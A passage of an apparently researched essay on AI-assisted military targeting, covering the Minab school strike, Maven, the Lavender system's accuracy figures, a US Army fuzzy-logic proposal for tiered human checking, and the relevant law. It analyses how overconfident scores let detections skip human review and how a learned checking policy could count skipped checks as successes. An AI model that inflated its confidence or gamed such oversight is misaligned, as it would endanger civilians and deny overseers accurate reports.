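These failures need different remedies. Linking the two systems could have brought the analyst's note to the people choosing targets, but it would not have helped with the general warnings, which commanders reportedly had and set aside. A more accurate confidence figure would not have helped with those either, unless the commanders were willing to let it delay a strike.

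A record's age is a reason to doubt it, but an officer can easily miss this when a database shows only the classification. Suppose 2% of military sites change to civilian use each year. A record that was certainly right when someone entered it would have a 0.98^10, or 82%, chance of still being right ten years later. The 2% rate is invented, but much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. If the database showed the date beside the classification, an officer could at least ask whether anyone had looked at the site since.

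Analysts updated some records before the war, but there were thousands and they ran out of time. They started with mobile targets and those that most threatened US forces, as Aydogan (2026) describes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. They left fixed sites for later, and many went unchecked. This order made sense for protecting American troops but was less suited to protecting civilians, because a building's use can easily change over ten years.

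#### What is known about the role of AI

The military planned the strikes with Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and manage targets. The Los Angeles Times reports that the school site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

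Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both the officials and the company could be right, because software can work as its contract requires while its users wrongly believe that it performs a particular check. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the newspaper that it had already caught some.

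The role any AI model played in selecting the school is much less clear. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, according to The Next Web. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

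Others blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The retired general David Petraeus has also said he believes a human made the final decision, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). But that person may have relied on what the software presented, so AI could still have played an important role earlier. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, which might settle how much people and AI each contributed.

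### One accuracy figure for thousands of people

An average can also hide doubt about one person. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

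According to the officers, the army manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that the system was correct for 90% of them. The army then approved its wide use. Officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a marked person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The size of the sample was not the main weakness. If 270 of 300 people really were militants, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group would run from about 86% to 93%. But even an exact figure of 90% would be an average over people with very different scores. Suppose 1,000 people are above the cut-off:

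| Score | People | Militants | Share correctly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the cut-off | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| Just above the cut-off | 400 | 312 | 78% |
| All marked people | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

An officer who applies the 90% to everyone would underestimate the risk of killing a civilian in the second group, where the chance of a mistake is 22%, eleven times the chance in the first group. The average accuracy also changes with the cut-off. If the army lowered the cut-off to add 500 people, of whom 300 were militants, accuracy over all 1,500 would fall to 80%. The officers told Abraham that the army did move the cut-off and at times used a broader definition of a militant, so accuracy measured under one cut-off and definition might not have held under another.

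For some people, the risk of error may be high even when the score is high. The officers said that Lavender could mistake police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives for militants because they communicated in ways similar to militants. It could also mark someone whose phone had once belonged to a militant. There may be too few such phone owners for these mistakes to noticeably affect the 90% figure.

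A check removes only the errors it can reveal. Suppose ten of the 100 people wrongly marked in the example were women and the rest were men. Confirming that each target was a man would remove the ten women, leaving 900 militants among 990 people, so accuracy would rise only from 90% to about 91%. An officer would need different evidence, such as who was using the phone now, to find most of the other mistakes.

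The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The officers were anonymous, and no outside body has published the scores or the sample. A rule requiring an independent examination could also coexist with a practice of 20-second checks. Settling the dispute would require records of how long analysts spent on each case, what they looked at and how often they rejected a name.

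### Using confidence to decide who checks

Some designers would use the confidence figure itself to decide how much checking a case receives. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose such a system for the US Army in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that in a large war, satellites and software could quickly produce thousands of possible targets. If ten analysts divided 1,000 detections among them and spent two minutes on each, they would need more than three hours, and many vehicles would have moved by then.

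Their proposal has two main inputs, the software's confidence in a detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. Together these determine one of three levels of checking:

- *Maximum*: a person verifies the result of every step.
- *Moderate*: the software carries out the steps, but a person inspects the identification or the assessment of unintended harm if either fails to meet a strict threshold.
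- *Minimum*: the software carries out every step before the final authorization.

A person always makes the final decision to fire.

The system chooses the level with fuzzy logic, a method that lets a value belong partly to two categories. In one example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 as half "low" and half "moderate". There are four ways to combine these categories, and each receives a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule for each combination recommends minimum checking (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1). Suppose the four rules give 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The weighted average is

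0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5

A result below 0.25 means minimum checking and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate checking.

Lowrance and colleagues chose this gradual method because a single fixed cut-off could send too many targets to the analysts or let too many mistakes through. They also thought commanders would find a dial more natural than a confidence threshold. A commander near a city full of civilians might set it low, and one whose troops were about to be overrun might set it high. The dial is easier to use than the threshold formula but less explicit, so two commanders could both choose 33 and have very different ideas of how many wrong strikes they were accepting.

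The proposal treats the classifier's scores as probabilities, although such scores are often overconfident, as earlier sections showed. Suppose the software assigns a score of 0.90 to each of 1,000 detections, and the commander's tolerance is high enough that they get only minimum checking, with no inspection by an analyst. If the scores are calibrated, 100 false targets reach the officer who gives the final authorization. If only 70% of the detections are real, 300 false targets reach the officer. An officer who catches half of the false targets would wrongly approve 50 in the first case and 150 in the second.

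Moderate checking does not prevent this, because it uses the same figure to decide whether a person needs to inspect the identification. A detection with an inflated figure can therefore avoid both kinds of check. An enemy could exploit the rule with a convincing decoy missile launcher, because people would be less likely to inspect a more convincing decoy. Underconfidence sends good detections to analysts unnecessarily, which lengthens the queue that the proposal was meant to shorten.

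Overconfidence would also be hard to discover. Analysts would mostly inspect targets with low or moderate confidence figures, so the military would learn little about the accuracy of the high ones. The paper suggests that future work could train an AI system to choose the level of checking, with rewards and penalties that depend on whether a human had to correct its past decisions. This could make the problem worse, because errors on uninspected targets would go uncorrected and the decision to skip the check could be counted as a success.

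A random sample would deal with much of this, as with the hospital's uninvestigated alerts. If analysts inspected 50 of the 1,000 detections in the example, they would expect to find about 45 real targets if the 0.90 figure were calibrated and about 35 if the true share were 70%. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. Lowrance and colleagues recommend spot checks of sensor data to find targets that the software missed, so sampling its detections as well would be a modest addition. They did not test the design, and name experiments as a next step.

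### Speed and human control

The strongest argument for AI in targeting is that people cannot examine all the available evidence in time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) acknowledges that there is a serious case for military AI because AI processes information at a scale and speed no human team can match. Lowrance and colleagues add that fatigue and combat stress do not impair software. People working with less automation also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone strike based on a misidentification killed ten civilians in Kabul.

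Better software might have prevented the strike on Minab. The fence, the separate entrance and the soccer pitch were visible in satellite images. A program that compared old records with recent images could have put the school on a list for human review, much as Palantir's new function is supposed to do. ARI's main reservation, about distribution shift, also applies to such a program. It might recognize a soccer pitch but miss a clinic in an ordinary-looking building.

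Critics reply that speed can leave people with no real chance to refuse what they are asked to approve. In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI with witnesses from organizations including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI makes possible.

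In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Many officers shared the work and did much of it beforehand, but analysts had not managed to update every record when the bombing began, so the military was already striking faster than it could check its records.

Both sides could agree that software saves time but disagree about how that time is used. If Maven cuts several hours of work to several minutes, staff could use the saved time to check old records. Officials who described the Minab investigation said the order for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for finalizing targets. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, their number fell from ten to one, and none of them reviewed the school site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, but this evidence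 supports the critics' view of how an army under pressure is likely to use the saved time.

The ship report suggests the same thing. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. They also worried that younger analysts, who are used to AI tools, question them too little. That worry is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

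### What the rules require

The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. It does not define "appropriate" with a number or require anyone to test whether stated probabilities match outcomes.

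The directive may not cover the software in these cases. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and a chatbot that identifies cargo is not part of a weapon. A planning system that recommends targets to staff is harder to classify. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He was mainly concerned with new autonomous weapons, not with how uncertainty reaches a commander.

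After the ship report became public, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department may have put AI adoption ahead of effective governance, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026). Some members of Congress have also taken steps to regulate military AI, but Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in how far these steps would protect civilians.

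The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia suggested a "reasonable military commander" as the standard for weighing military gain against civilian harm. The law of war judges that commander on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what investigators learn later. A commander who approves a strike because of a confident but false report may therefore have acted reasonably. Leaving uncertainty out of a report is especially troubling because it can both cause a wrongful death and excuse the person who authorized the strike.

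The law limits that excuse by requiring commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". If commanders knew the records were out of date and had time to check, they could not easily rely on them.

A treaty known as Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or other normally civilian building is not serving a military purpose. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has included a similar presumption of civilian status. The rule works only if the doubt reaches the person deciding. An officer who sees "Revolutionary Guard facility" on a screen has no reason to apply a presumption about schools. The rule also sets no threshold for how probable military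 use must be to overcome the presumption.

For civilian systems, the European Union's AI Act is more specific. It sets duties for "high-risk" uses, which include many medical devices and software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Three of its duties come close to requiring calibration:

- A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the supplier measured it.
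- The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard it, and remain aware of automation bias.
- The system must automatically keep records of its operation.

None of these duties mentions calibration. A supplier could state that its triage software is right 95% of the time without showing that its risk estimates are calibrated. The required records could help a hospital check the calibration if it also recorded what happened to the patients. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement stays the same whatever confidence level the system reports.

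Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital buying such a system needs to check which date now applies.

Even when the duties apply, they would probably not cover the alarm on the director's screen. Hospital networks are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, and its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components. If the director wants to know how often claims stated with 0.87 confidence were correct, the hospital will have to ask for that record in its contract with the supplier.
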